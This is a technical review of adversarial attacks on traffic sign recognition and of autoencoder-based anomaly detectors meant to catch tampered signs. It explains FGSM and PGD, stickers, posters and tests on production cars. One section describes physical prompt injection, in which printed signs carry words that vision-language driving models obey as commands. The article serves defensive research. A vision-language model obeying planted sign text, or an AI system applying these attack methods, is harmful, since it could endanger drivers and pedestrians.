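# Detecting tampered traffic signs with deep anomaly detectors on in-vehicle hardware

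## Traffic sign recognition, tampering and anomaly detection

Traffic sign recognition means finding road signs in a vehicle's camera images and working out what each sign means. Cars use the result to show the current speed limit, warn drivers who exceed it and, in more automated cars, help set the speed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer cars with windshield cameras for sign recognition.

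Neural networks now do nearly all traffic sign recognition, and they sometimes misread a sign that any driver would read correctly. This can happen because of dirt or snow, or because someone has added stickers or paint, cast light on the sign or changed the camera's image. A *tampered sign* is one that a person has altered in one of these ways, so that the system misreads it. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) points out that sign recognition relies on the camera alone, so a laser scanner cannot correct the mistake. One remedy is an *anomaly detector*, a model that scores how far each input departs from normal. A high score flags the sign before the vehicle acts on it.

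### From the camera to the driving decision

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete recognition system that fairly represents how such systems work. A detection network draws a box around anything in the frame that looks like a sign, without deciding which sign it is. To save computation, it runs only on every k-th frame. Between those frames, a tracker predicts where each box has moved. The tracker also gives each sign an identity number that lasts while the sign stays in view. The system drops boxes that are too small to read, widens the others slightly to include the sign's edge and mounting, and cuts each one out of the frame. The resulting *crop* is a small part of a camera frame that contains one sign. A second network, the classifier, then assigns a probability to each of 41 sign classes, and the most probable class becomes the label.

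Blur, glare or a passing truck can change a sign's label from one frame to the next, so the system keeps the last five classifications of each tracked sign and uses the most frequent label. It locks that label once it has appeared often enough and with enough average confidence, after which only strong contrary evidence can change it. The label goes to the planner, the software that decides on speed and path, or to the dashboard in a simpler car. Voting removes intermittent errors but probably does little against a sticker, which is there in every frame.

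Commercial systems seem to store detected signs for longer. Wang's team found that once the cars they tested had detected a sign, the cars kept its type and position until they had passed it. An attacker therefore has to fool the system only once to make a false sign register, but hiding a real sign means fooling it at every moment when it could detect the sign. An anomaly detector in such a car has to flag a sign before its label is stored, or the system has to allow stored labels to be deleted. The later stages can also prevent an error from having any effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detection network fail more than 70% of the time without changing what the whole driving system did.

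### Where an anomaly detector can sit

The detector can score the crop before the classifier receives it. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, did this with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. They trained it only on clean crops, so a crop that it rebuilds badly gets a high score. This method works with any classifier and can hold back a suspicious crop. But the classifier has to wait for the score, which increases *latency*, the time from an input's arrival to the result.

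A detector can also run beside the classifier, either on the same crop at the same time or on values computed inside the classifier. Martinović and colleagues built a detector that takes in the classifier's feature maps, the grids of intermediate values in its last convolutional layer. They used these maps because faint noise changes them noticeably but hardly changes the crop. Since the detector depends on one classifier's feature maps, anyone who retrains the classifier will usually have to retrain the detector too.

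A detector that runs after the classifier can check only the class probabilities or the sequence of labels given to a tracked sign. This check needs almost no computation, but it is weak because the classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence. In an early experiment from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network misread 89.4% of images of handwritten digits that had been altered to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

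All of these positions require a crop of the sign. If tampering stops the detection network from finding the sign, there is no crop to score. Catching this kind of tampering would require a model that scores the whole frame, or an outside source such as a map of where signs should be. Most alterations that researchers have tried on crops make the classifier confuse one sign with another, so good results on crops don't show whether a system can catch tampering that hides a sign from the detection network.

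### Four kinds of alteration

Alterations can occur at different points between the sign and the classifier. *Adversarial noise* is added at the last point, in the digital image. It consists of small pixel changes, spread over the image and computed to make a network misclassify the sign, and a person may not notice them.

Stickers and paint alter the sign itself. An *adversarial patch* is a visible, localized pattern, such as a printed sticker, designed to make a network err. According to Pavlitska's survey, the best-known case dates to 2017, when Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on signs in a pattern that resembled ordinary graffiti. Other researchers have printed posters that cover the whole face of a sign, or altered a logo or advertisement so that a classifier misclassifies it as a traffic sign. One group put a translucent sticker on the camera lens, where it affected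 every stop sign in view.

Researchers have attacked traffic signs with laser beams, projectors, reflected sunlight and shadows, which leave no mark on the sign. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* that these methods usually depend on controlled or dim lighting, which limits when and where they work.

The remaining kind of change is innocent: fading, rust, cracks, dirt, snow, and graffiti that isn't meant to fool a classifier. It is far more common than any attack. A sign in this state does not count as tampered, so flagging it is a false alarm, even though the classifier may well misread it and a driver might be glad of the warning. Attacks can also be made to look like ordinary damage. Irshad and colleagues trained a network to generate realistic damage on pictures of signs, then searched for patterns of cracks, corrosion and peeling paint that misled a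 classifier, and found some. An anomaly detector uses only the sign's appearance, and in this case an attack and neglect look nearly the same.

### How adversarial noise works

The simplest recipe for adversarial noise is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It starts from the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make the answer worse. FGSM moves every pixel value one step in that direction:

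x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the attacked image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so each pixel value rises or falls by ε unless its gradient is exactly zero.

Goodfellow's team explained in the 2014 paper that such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε · m · n. A crop of 50 by 50 pixels in three colors has 7,500 values. If ε = 0.01 and, for example, all the weights have size 0.01, the shift is 0.75. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n and is about 0.009 here. The computed noise is therefore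 about 87 times as effective without changing any pixel more. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's team argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step in small moves, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. It therefore has the same limit as FGSM but searches more thoroughly within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has been a standard test since. In their usual form, both methods target the classifier without taking an anomaly detector into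 account, so noise that is worse for the classifier is not necessarily harder to detect.

### Why a sticker is a different test

To add adversarial noise, an attacker must be able to change the image between the camera and the network. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) calls this difficult in the real world, and an attacker with that much access to a car's electronics might find it simpler to replace the network's output label. Simply printing the noise on a sign would not work either. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) rules out such pixel-by-pixel changes as a physical attack, and according to *AdvScene* (2026), a physical pattern has to survive changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, as well as printing flaws and sensor noise.

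Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much less effective adversarial patches become when printed. They computed patches against two object detection networks for five objects, including a stop sign, and photographed the objects from half a meter away. The networks' average confidence in the object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the picture digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer and stuck on the object. For the stop sign under one of the networks, confidence was 1.00 without a patch, 0.82 with the digital patch and 0.99 with the printed one.

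Part of the loss came from the printed colors, and part from the camera. The team photographed an unchanged indoor scene every 30 seconds, and on average 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The largest change in any pixel was about 75 of 255 brightness levels. For comparison, Martinović and colleagues tested adversarial noise with ε between 0.001 and 0.1, and 0.1 is about 25 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Most pixels in Biton's photographs will have changed much less than the worst one, and some computed patterns survive printing. The patches in this experiment also came from two older methods at their default settings. Researchers have since made patterns sturdier, mainly by computing them over many simulated or photographed views of the sign, but those patterns tend to be larger and more conspicuous.

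Adversarial noise is faint and spread across the whole image, while a sticker is a strong change in one place. An anomaly score averaged over the whole crop can pick up the noise but dilute the effect of a small sticker, and a score based on the most unusual region can pick up the sticker but miss the noise. Experiments with FGSM and PGD are common because they are easy to run, exactly repeatable and adjustable in strength. A high detection rate in such an experiment is evidence that the detector would catch an intruder altering the car's data stream, but only weak evidence that it would catch someone putting stickers on a sign.

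### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use the network's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the network. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained weights.

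A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training or downloading a substitute network and computing the tampering against that. The tampering often works to some degree on the real target too, because different networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of attack the most realistic threat to cars on sale, since manufacturers keep their recognition software secret and nobody has a general way to reverse-engineer it.

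In many experiments, the attacker knows the traffic sign classifier but not the anomaly detector. An *informed attacker* knows both and designs the tampering to pass the detector. NIST includes knowledge of the defenses in its definition of the white-box setting, so an attack that ignores the detector is not fully white-box by that definition, even if the study calls it white-box.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

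An anomaly detector gives each sign a score and flags the sign if the score is above a chosen *threshold*. The *detection rate*, which many studies call recall, is the share of tampered signs that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of untampered signs that it flags.

In an invented example of ten crops, the five clean ones score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55, and the five tampered ones score 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

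| Threshold | Tampered crops flagged | Detection rate | Clean crops flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.58 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Raising the threshold removes the false alarm but also makes the detector miss one tampered sign. Both rows use the same detector, so readers need the false positive rate to interpret the detection rate.

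To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampered crop scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the tampered crop scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

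The area under the ROC curve includes thresholds that would be unusable in a car, such as those that flag half of all clean signs. Two detectors with the same area can therefore have very different detection rates at the low false positive rates that matter on the road.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common tampered signs are. In the example, it is 80% at the threshold of 0.40 because half the crops are tampered. If one crop in 1,000 were tampered, the same detector would raise about 250 false flags for each correct one, and precision would be 0.4%. Real tampering is presumably even rarer.

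### The German benchmark

Many of the experiments use the same image dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built it from about ten hours of video that they recorded during the day on German roads in 2010. It holds 51,840 crops in 43 classes. According to the benchmark's website, the crops range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, including a margin of about 10% around the sign. Recognizing these signs when they are clean is nearly a solved problem, since the best entry in the 2011 competition got 99.46% right, compared with 98.84% for human readers. So when a modern classifier fails on a tampered GTSRB crop, the tampering is almost certainly the reason.

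The crops show only a little over 1,700 physical signs, with 30 pictures of each taken as the car drove past. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all the pictures of a sign on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the 12,630 test crops come from about 420 signs. A false positive rate measured on this test set is based on those 420 signs, all German and photographed in daylight. It is also a rate per crop, whereas a driver would notice false alarms per sign. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of crops, and a single flag is enough to raise the alarm, the chance of a false alarm for a sign with 30 crops is between 1% (if the errors always fall on the same signs) and 26% (if they are independent).

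GTSRB also has no tampered signs, so researchers add the tampering themselves, usually as noise or pasted patches. It has no full camera frames either, so they skip the step of locating the sign. Pavlitska and colleagues list alternatives, including the American LISA dataset and the Chinese TT100K, which has 221 classes and large street scenes. However, they found that studies of attacks on classifiers had kept to GTSRB and LISA.

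### The computer in the car

All of this has to run on an *embedded processor*, a low-power computer in the vehicle, usually with a graphics processor or a neural accelerator. Mishra and colleagues used an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 gigabytes of memory shared by all programs. A data center could run a far larger anomaly detector, but a round trip over a mobile network takes up part of the short time a sign is in view, and may never finish in a tunnel or a rural dead spot. The German recordings, at 25 frames per second, yielded about 5 to 250 pictures per sign, which is 0.2 to 10 seconds. The anomaly detector therefore has to run in the car and share the processor's time, memory and power with the networks that find and read the signs.

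## Tests of altered signs on recognition systems and cars

Eykholt and colleagues had already fooled a sign classifier with graffiti-like stickers. In 2018 they attacked detection networks, which have to find a stop sign in the frame as well as name it. Their printed patterns had an *attack success rate* (the share of attacked inputs that the recognition system gets wrong) of 63.5% on the network they were designed for. According to figures that Wang and colleagues later collected, the rate was 18.9% on other networks, which is the realistic case for a car.

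*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, in real driving conditions. McAfee, a security software company, later ran a better-known test on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras (Fortune, February 2020). Four computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85. The researchers gradually reduced the alteration to a strip of black tape about two inches long on the 3, and the camera still read 85. With cruise control taking its speed from the sign, the car began to accelerate toward 85 before the driver braked.

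McAfee described the misreading as highly reproducible but gave no success rate. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly in a few tests. The alteration was plain tape with no computed texture, so an anomaly detector that looks for such textures would have nothing to find.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, filmed altered 40 km/h signs at up to 30 m and up to 60° to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night, collecting more than 100,000 frames. They had designed the patterns to fool YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detection network. In a drive-by test at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, one pattern hid the sign from the network in 96% of 824 frames. Another made the network read it as some other sign in 90% of 525 frames, and a third made the network read it as 60 in 93% of 645 frames. The network also identified a poster that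 did not look like a sign to people as a 5 km/h limit in 60% of 630 frames.

Results varied widely around these averages. When the sign stood 1.5 m high, the pattern meant to turn 40 into 60 worked in only 3% of frames at 25 to 30 m. It also transferred poorly to two other detection networks, with success rates of 2% and 0%, compared with 71% and 98% for the hiding pattern. Jia's team then drove a 2021-model car past two of the altered signs, and the car failed to display the 40 limit both times. The team later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that it had tried each alteration on the car only once.

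### Natural-looking patches at short range

Recent work has tried to make the alterations less conspicuous. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested patches made with an image generator, starting from its categories for peacock, dog and bear. They placed a stop sign at five distances, from 0.30 to 0.90 m, in front of a small research car and ran a compact version of YOLOv5 on the car's own processor. They tried five patches, including plain white and black squares for comparison, in three sizes and three positions at each distance, for a total of 225 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the network's confidence over 15 seconds while the car stood still.

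At 0.30 m, confidence was 0.78 without a patch, and the large animal patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.90 m, no animal patch changed average confidence by more than 0.02. Some patches raised confidence by about that much elsewhere in the experiment. Plain squares sometimes lowered confidence more than animal patches did. At 0.60 m, a large black square lowered it by 0.15, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the large animal patches, so part of the effect came from covering the sign.

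The large patch filled 14.2% of the camera picture at 0.30 m. By the inverse-square rule, it would fill about 1.6% at 0.90 m, which is still more than a whole roadside sign usually fills. Patches of this kind would therefore probably have little effect on a car in a normal driving lane. D'Urso and colleagues reported changes in confidence but not how often the network missed the sign, so their experiment has no attack success rate to compare with the others.

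Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered only a thin band along the sign's edge, using colors close to the sign's own. The band covered less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the highest success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, head-on and from 15° to either side, taking 18 pictures per sign category. They then cropped the pictures and gave them to the classifiers.

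The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier Ji's team designed it for, compared with 84.1% in the best digital test. On the other three classifiers, it succeeded in 43.3% to 51.7% of cases. All four had read the unaltered prints correctly. The drop from screen to paper would probably be larger for typical examples, because the team printed those that had transferred best between classifiers. Success also fell with distance, even within 1.5 m, though viewing angle made little difference. The team used image-similarity measures to judge how inconspicuous the band was and has not yet tested this with human viewers.

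Researchers commonly test altered signs by photographing them from a few meters away. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four ordinary classifiers on photographs of an altered Speed Limit 35 sign taken at four distances from 0.76 to 4.58 m. These classifiers got the sign wrong in 10 of the 16 cases, and hardened versions got it wrong in 4. Such tests include real printing and a real camera, but they leave out the detection network, the tracker and the car's long approach to the sign.

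### Hiding signs from production cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The attacks, which hide a sign from a detection network, came from Eykholt's team, Jia's team, and a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks they were designed for. The researchers then drove each car at 5 mph toward a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, starting roughly 50 m away, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

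The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each. The car registered the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of combinations, while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attackers had not designed for. The attack from Jia and colleagues failed in all ten of its combinations, although it had worked on their 2021 car. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, which read every altered speed limit sign correctly.

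The low speed probably helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph, so the recognition systems had around six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would on an ordinary street. The 6.67% figure is good evidence that published hiding attacks don't work on cars in general, but it may be too low for traffic at normal speed.

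### What a car's memory does to the odds

Wang's team suspected that the failures occurred partly because the cars store a sign until they pass it. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there.

The consequences can be worked out with simple probability. Divide the approach to a sign into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store what it detects, and suppose that an attack works with probability x in each period. The chances of hiding a real sign (success in every period) and of faking one (success in at least one) are then:

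P(hide) = xᵐ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 0.5 and there are five periods, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to printed stop signs measured outdoors at 0 to 30 m, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table gives the hiding success rates averaged over distance, and then the estimates for a car that keeps detected signs in memory. "Other networks" refers to six networks that the attackers had not designed the signs for.

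| Hiding attack | Known network, average | Known network, with memory | Other networks, average | Other networks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack from Jia's team hid the stop sign in 89% of frames within 5 m but in only 3% of frames at 15 to 20 m. A car that stores the signs it detects would therefore almost certainly have stored the stop sign before getting close.

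The formula treats the periods as independent, but a sticker that fools a network at 20 m will often fool it at 19 m too, so the true odds are probably less extreme in both directions. Memory also can't fully explain the failures. The one car without sign memory resisted all six stop-sign alterations, while the car that missed two of them had it. With so few cars this could be chance, but differences between the manufacturers' networks seem to matter at least as much as memory.

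### Posters that cars read as signs

If memory makes false signs easy to plant, attacks that plant them should work better on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that recognition systems identify as traffic signs. The posters matter here because the detection network draws a box around them and passes on the crop as it would for any sign, although they are not strictly tampered signs, since nobody has altered a real one.

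The team filmed 60 cm posters at distances up to 30 m, from several angles and in three kinds of light. YOLOv5 classified them as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The poster meant to pass for a 5 km/h limit succeeded in at least 96% of frames by day and by night. The stop-sign poster succeeded in 85% of frames in sun, 75% under cloud and 48% at night. On six other detection networks, its success rate in sunlight averaged about 90%. The lowest rate was 64%, and on that network it dropped to 17% beyond 25 m.

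Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past posters in front of the car or off to the side, ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The false sign, a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This is compatible with the 6.67% that Wang's team measured, since planting a sign and hiding one are different tasks, and both results fit the expected effect of the cars' memory for signs quite well. But two cars and two types of sign are a small sample, and the posters were a newer and stronger kind of attack, so it isn't clear how much of the 97% is due to memory.

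People were harder to fool. Of 121 participants, 21% thought that the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought that the posters looked like something from daily life, so the posters are more conspicuous than the success rates might suggest. Existing defenses still did poorly. Against three tools that look for adversarial patches, the attack succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time, and the most effective tool also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4%. A fourth tool, which checks whether an image fits the meaning of its label, caught posters without lettering but missed those with lettering.

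Because the car stores the signs it recognizes, a defense also has to succeed more often against a false sign than against a hiding attack. A hiding attack fails if the system recognizes the sign in any one of the periods in which the car could store it. An anomaly detector has to flag a false sign in every such period, unless a late flag can delete what the car has already stored.

### Signs with text for vision-language models

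Some experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text, to describe the scene and decide what to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited these models' ability to read by placing signs with readable words in a scene so that the model would treat the words as a command. On real driving photographs, the attack succeeded against a system called DriveLM in up to 81.8% of cases. In one example, the model correctly decided to stop for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed, but followed the instruction when the same word appeared in slightly different colors.

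UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a test in which the team drove a small robotic car past printed signs in the corridors of a university building, under varied lighting. The work did not include attacks on a full-size car. The attack's best success rate in this test was at least 87%. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, both well behind current models, and heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reports that success rates varied greatly between models.

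A detector that scores crops of traffic signs would probably miss such an attack. The text can be on a poster or placard that the sign detection network never boxes, and even if the network does box it, clean printed lettering doesn't look damaged or noisy. The attack works through the meaning of the words, so a defense would have to act on the language model's input or its decision.

### What an anomaly detector has to cope with

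A detector that works on crops has to handle a wide range of alterations. The McAfee test used tape, an everyday object, on a tiny part of the sign. Ji and colleagues used a band along the edge, where a crop normally contains a border anyway. The DiffSign posters replace the whole face of the sign, leaving no untampered part for comparison.

Small alterations are much harder to see from a distance. For example, a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60° field of view captures a 60 cm wide sign 30 m away at a width of about 35 pixels. A two-inch strip of tape on the sign is 3 pixels long, and an edge band that takes up 4% of the width is between 1 and 2 pixels thick. An anomaly score can reveal little from so few pixels. However, the classifier has the same few pixels, and the tests at short range found that patches also lose their effect with distance. Small stickers therefore become hard to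 detect at roughly the distance where they stop being dangerous, although nobody has shown that the two distances coincide. Whole-sign posters, by contrast, still worked at 30 m.

How early the detector must flag an altered sign depends on which label the car keeps. As Wang and colleagues point out, if an alteration changes one sign into another and the car never replaces a stored label, the car keeps its first reading, which is taken from farthest away. If later readings can replace earlier ones, the car keeps the speed limit it reads last before passing the sign, when the crop is large and sharp. An anomaly detector that works only on large crops could therefore be adequate for a car that replaces stored labels but nearly useless for one that doesn't.

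Researchers made and placed the altered signs in all these experiments, so the success rates don't measure how often people tamper with signs on real roads. McAfee considered harm from its attack feasible but called the work "highly academic at this time" and told Fortune that it was not a serious risk to motorists. An estimate of how common tampering is would have to come from other sources, such as road authorities' maintenance records or flags from cars in use. Without one, a detector's precision on the road remains unknown, even if it does well in tests.

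## Experiments with detectors trained only on clean signs

Because nobody can predict every way a sign might be altered, many researchers train their detectors only on clean signs and have them flag anything that differs. Most use an autoencoder, assuming that a network trained only on clean signs will reconstruct tampered ones poorly. The experiments only partly support this assumption.

### From autoencoder to detector

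An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which compresses the crop x into a short list of numbers, z = f(x), and a decoder g, which turns that list back into an image, x̂ = g(z). The 7,500 values of a 50 by 50 crop may shrink to a few hundred numbers or fewer. That is too few to copy the crop pixel by pixel, so the network has to learn what signs have in common, such as red rims, white faces and the shapes of digits.

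Training adjusts both halves to make the mean squared error over clean crops as small as possible. For one crop with n values, this error is

L(x, x̂) = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

After training, the same quantity, called the *reconstruction error*, serves as the anomaly score. Ideally, the autoencoder rebuilds a stickered sign without the sticker, so the sticker shows up in the difference between the input and the reconstruction.

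To choose a threshold, developers usually run the autoencoder on clean crops that it didn't train on, sort the errors and pick a percentile, which requires no tampered signs. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which uses an autoencoder to spot malicious computer traffic, takes the 95th percentile. With that threshold, 5% of the clean validation crops would be flagged as tampered. The developer therefore chooses the false positive rate but not the detection rate that results from it.

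The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for signs like those in the validation set. In GTSRB, a random split would put pictures of the same physical sign into both the training and the validation crops. The autoencoder would then reconstruct the validation crops better than crops of new signs, so the threshold would be too low and the detector would flag more than 5% of clean crops of new signs.

### Why small stickers and faint noise slip through

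Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that a typical clean crop has a mean squared error of 0.004, and that the threshold is 0.009. A sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 50 by 50 crop, or 4% of it. The autoencoder rebuilds the sign without the sticker, and the two images differ there by 0.3 in each value, which is a squared error of 0.09. The error for the whole crop is then

0.96 × 0.004 + 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0074

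The autoencoder has removed the sticker perfectly, but the detector still misses it, because 2,400 ordinary pixels dilute 100 unusual ones.

A local score avoids this by averaging the error inside a small window, sliding the window across the crop and keeping the highest value. With a window of 10 by 10 pixels, the sticker scores 0.09. Clean crops also score higher on this measure, since their worst window usually lies on an edge that the autoencoder has blurred. The local score therefore needs its own threshold, here 0.035, which must be set using the highest window score from each clean crop. A 50 by 50 crop contains 1,681 such windows, so a threshold that 5% of individual windows exceed would flag far more than 5% of clean crops.

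Adversarial noise has the opposite effect. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by ε, so if the autoencoder leaves the noise out of the rebuilt image, the squared error rises by about ε² across the whole image. The table extends the invented example to a smaller sticker and two strengths of noise.

| Crop | Average over the crop (threshold 0.009) | Highest window (threshold 0.035) |
|---|---|---|
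| Clean | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Sticker, 10×10 pixels | 0.007, missed | 0.090, flagged |
| Sticker, 5×5 pixels | 0.005, missed | 0.026, missed |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 0.014, flagged | 0.030, missed |
| Noise, ε = 0.03 | 0.005, missed | 0.021, missed |

Squaring the error makes faint noise very hard to detect this way. Noise a third as strong adds only a ninth as much error, so as noise weakens, the error it adds soon becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean crops.

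In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) measured how much the window size matters when detecting training photographs into which someone has inserted adversarial patches. They used ordinary photographs of 320 by 320 pixels, not signs, and blended one patch into each at a random place. The table gives the AUROC for several window and patch widths, in pixels.

| Window | Patch 10 | Patch 15 | Patch 25 | Patch 40 |
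|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| 15 | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
| 40 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.755 | 0.986 |

Each patch was easiest to detect with a window of its own width. With a wider window, detection of small patches was about as accurate as guessing, and the 10-pixel patch was nearly undetectable even with a 10-pixel window. A developer who doesn't know the size of the sticker could run several window sizes at once, but each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. Sign crops vary less than photographs of random scenes, so the same method might do somewhat better on them.

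The pattern on the patch also affected detection. A checkerboard was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest, probably because it had less contrast. This suggests that alterations like the edge band from Ji's team, whose colors were close to the sign's own, would also be hard to detect.

### Squared error and structural similarity

Squared error compares each pixel only with its counterpart in the rebuilt image. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018) showed in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders* that this can mislead factory inspection. The error is large when the autoencoder rebuilds an edge of a sound product slightly out of place, and small when a clearly visible defect is about as bright as its surroundings.

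They replaced squared error with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares small windows. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean brightness of a window in the original and in the rebuilt image, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern. Then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + 0.01)(2σ₁₂ + 0.03) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + 0.01)(σ₁² + σ₂² + 0.03)]

The small constants keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. Identical windows give 1, so 1 − SSIM can serve as an anomaly score.

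Bergmann's team mostly used windows of 11 by 11 pixels. In one such window, the autoencoder might rebuild a sharp black-and-white edge one pixel out of place. In another, it might smooth a faint checkered pattern, with values alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, into flat gray.

| Window | Mean squared error | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Edge one pixel out of place | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Faint pattern smoothed away | 0.01 | 0.25 |

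Squared error is nine times higher for the harmless edge than for the pattern, while SSIM rates the pattern as worse. Traffic signs consist largely of sharp edges between contrasting colors, so this difference should matter at least as much for them as for factory goods.

On microscope images of nanofibers, switching from squared error to SSIM raised the AUROC for locating defects from 0.688 to 0.966 with the same network. But those images were gray textures, and SSIM computed on gray images misses color changes that don't affect brightness, so a sign detector would have to compute it for each color. SSIM also doesn't help much with faint noise. For noise with ε = 0.01 on a flat gray area, the formula gives a score of only 0.003.

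### Adversarial noise on German signs

Martinović and colleagues tested autoencoders against FGSM and PGD on GTSRB crops resized to 50 by 50 pixels. Their classifier correctly classified 98.8% of the clean test crops. As they raised ε in steps from 0 to 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy to 25.5%, and PGD reduced it more.

The team first tried to repair the attacked crops with an autoencoder trained to turn them back into their clean versions. Unlike the detectors, this network was trained on tampered images. At best, it raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points under FGSM (at ε = 0.04) and by about 30 under PGD (at ε = 0.03), which the team judged was not enough for a car.

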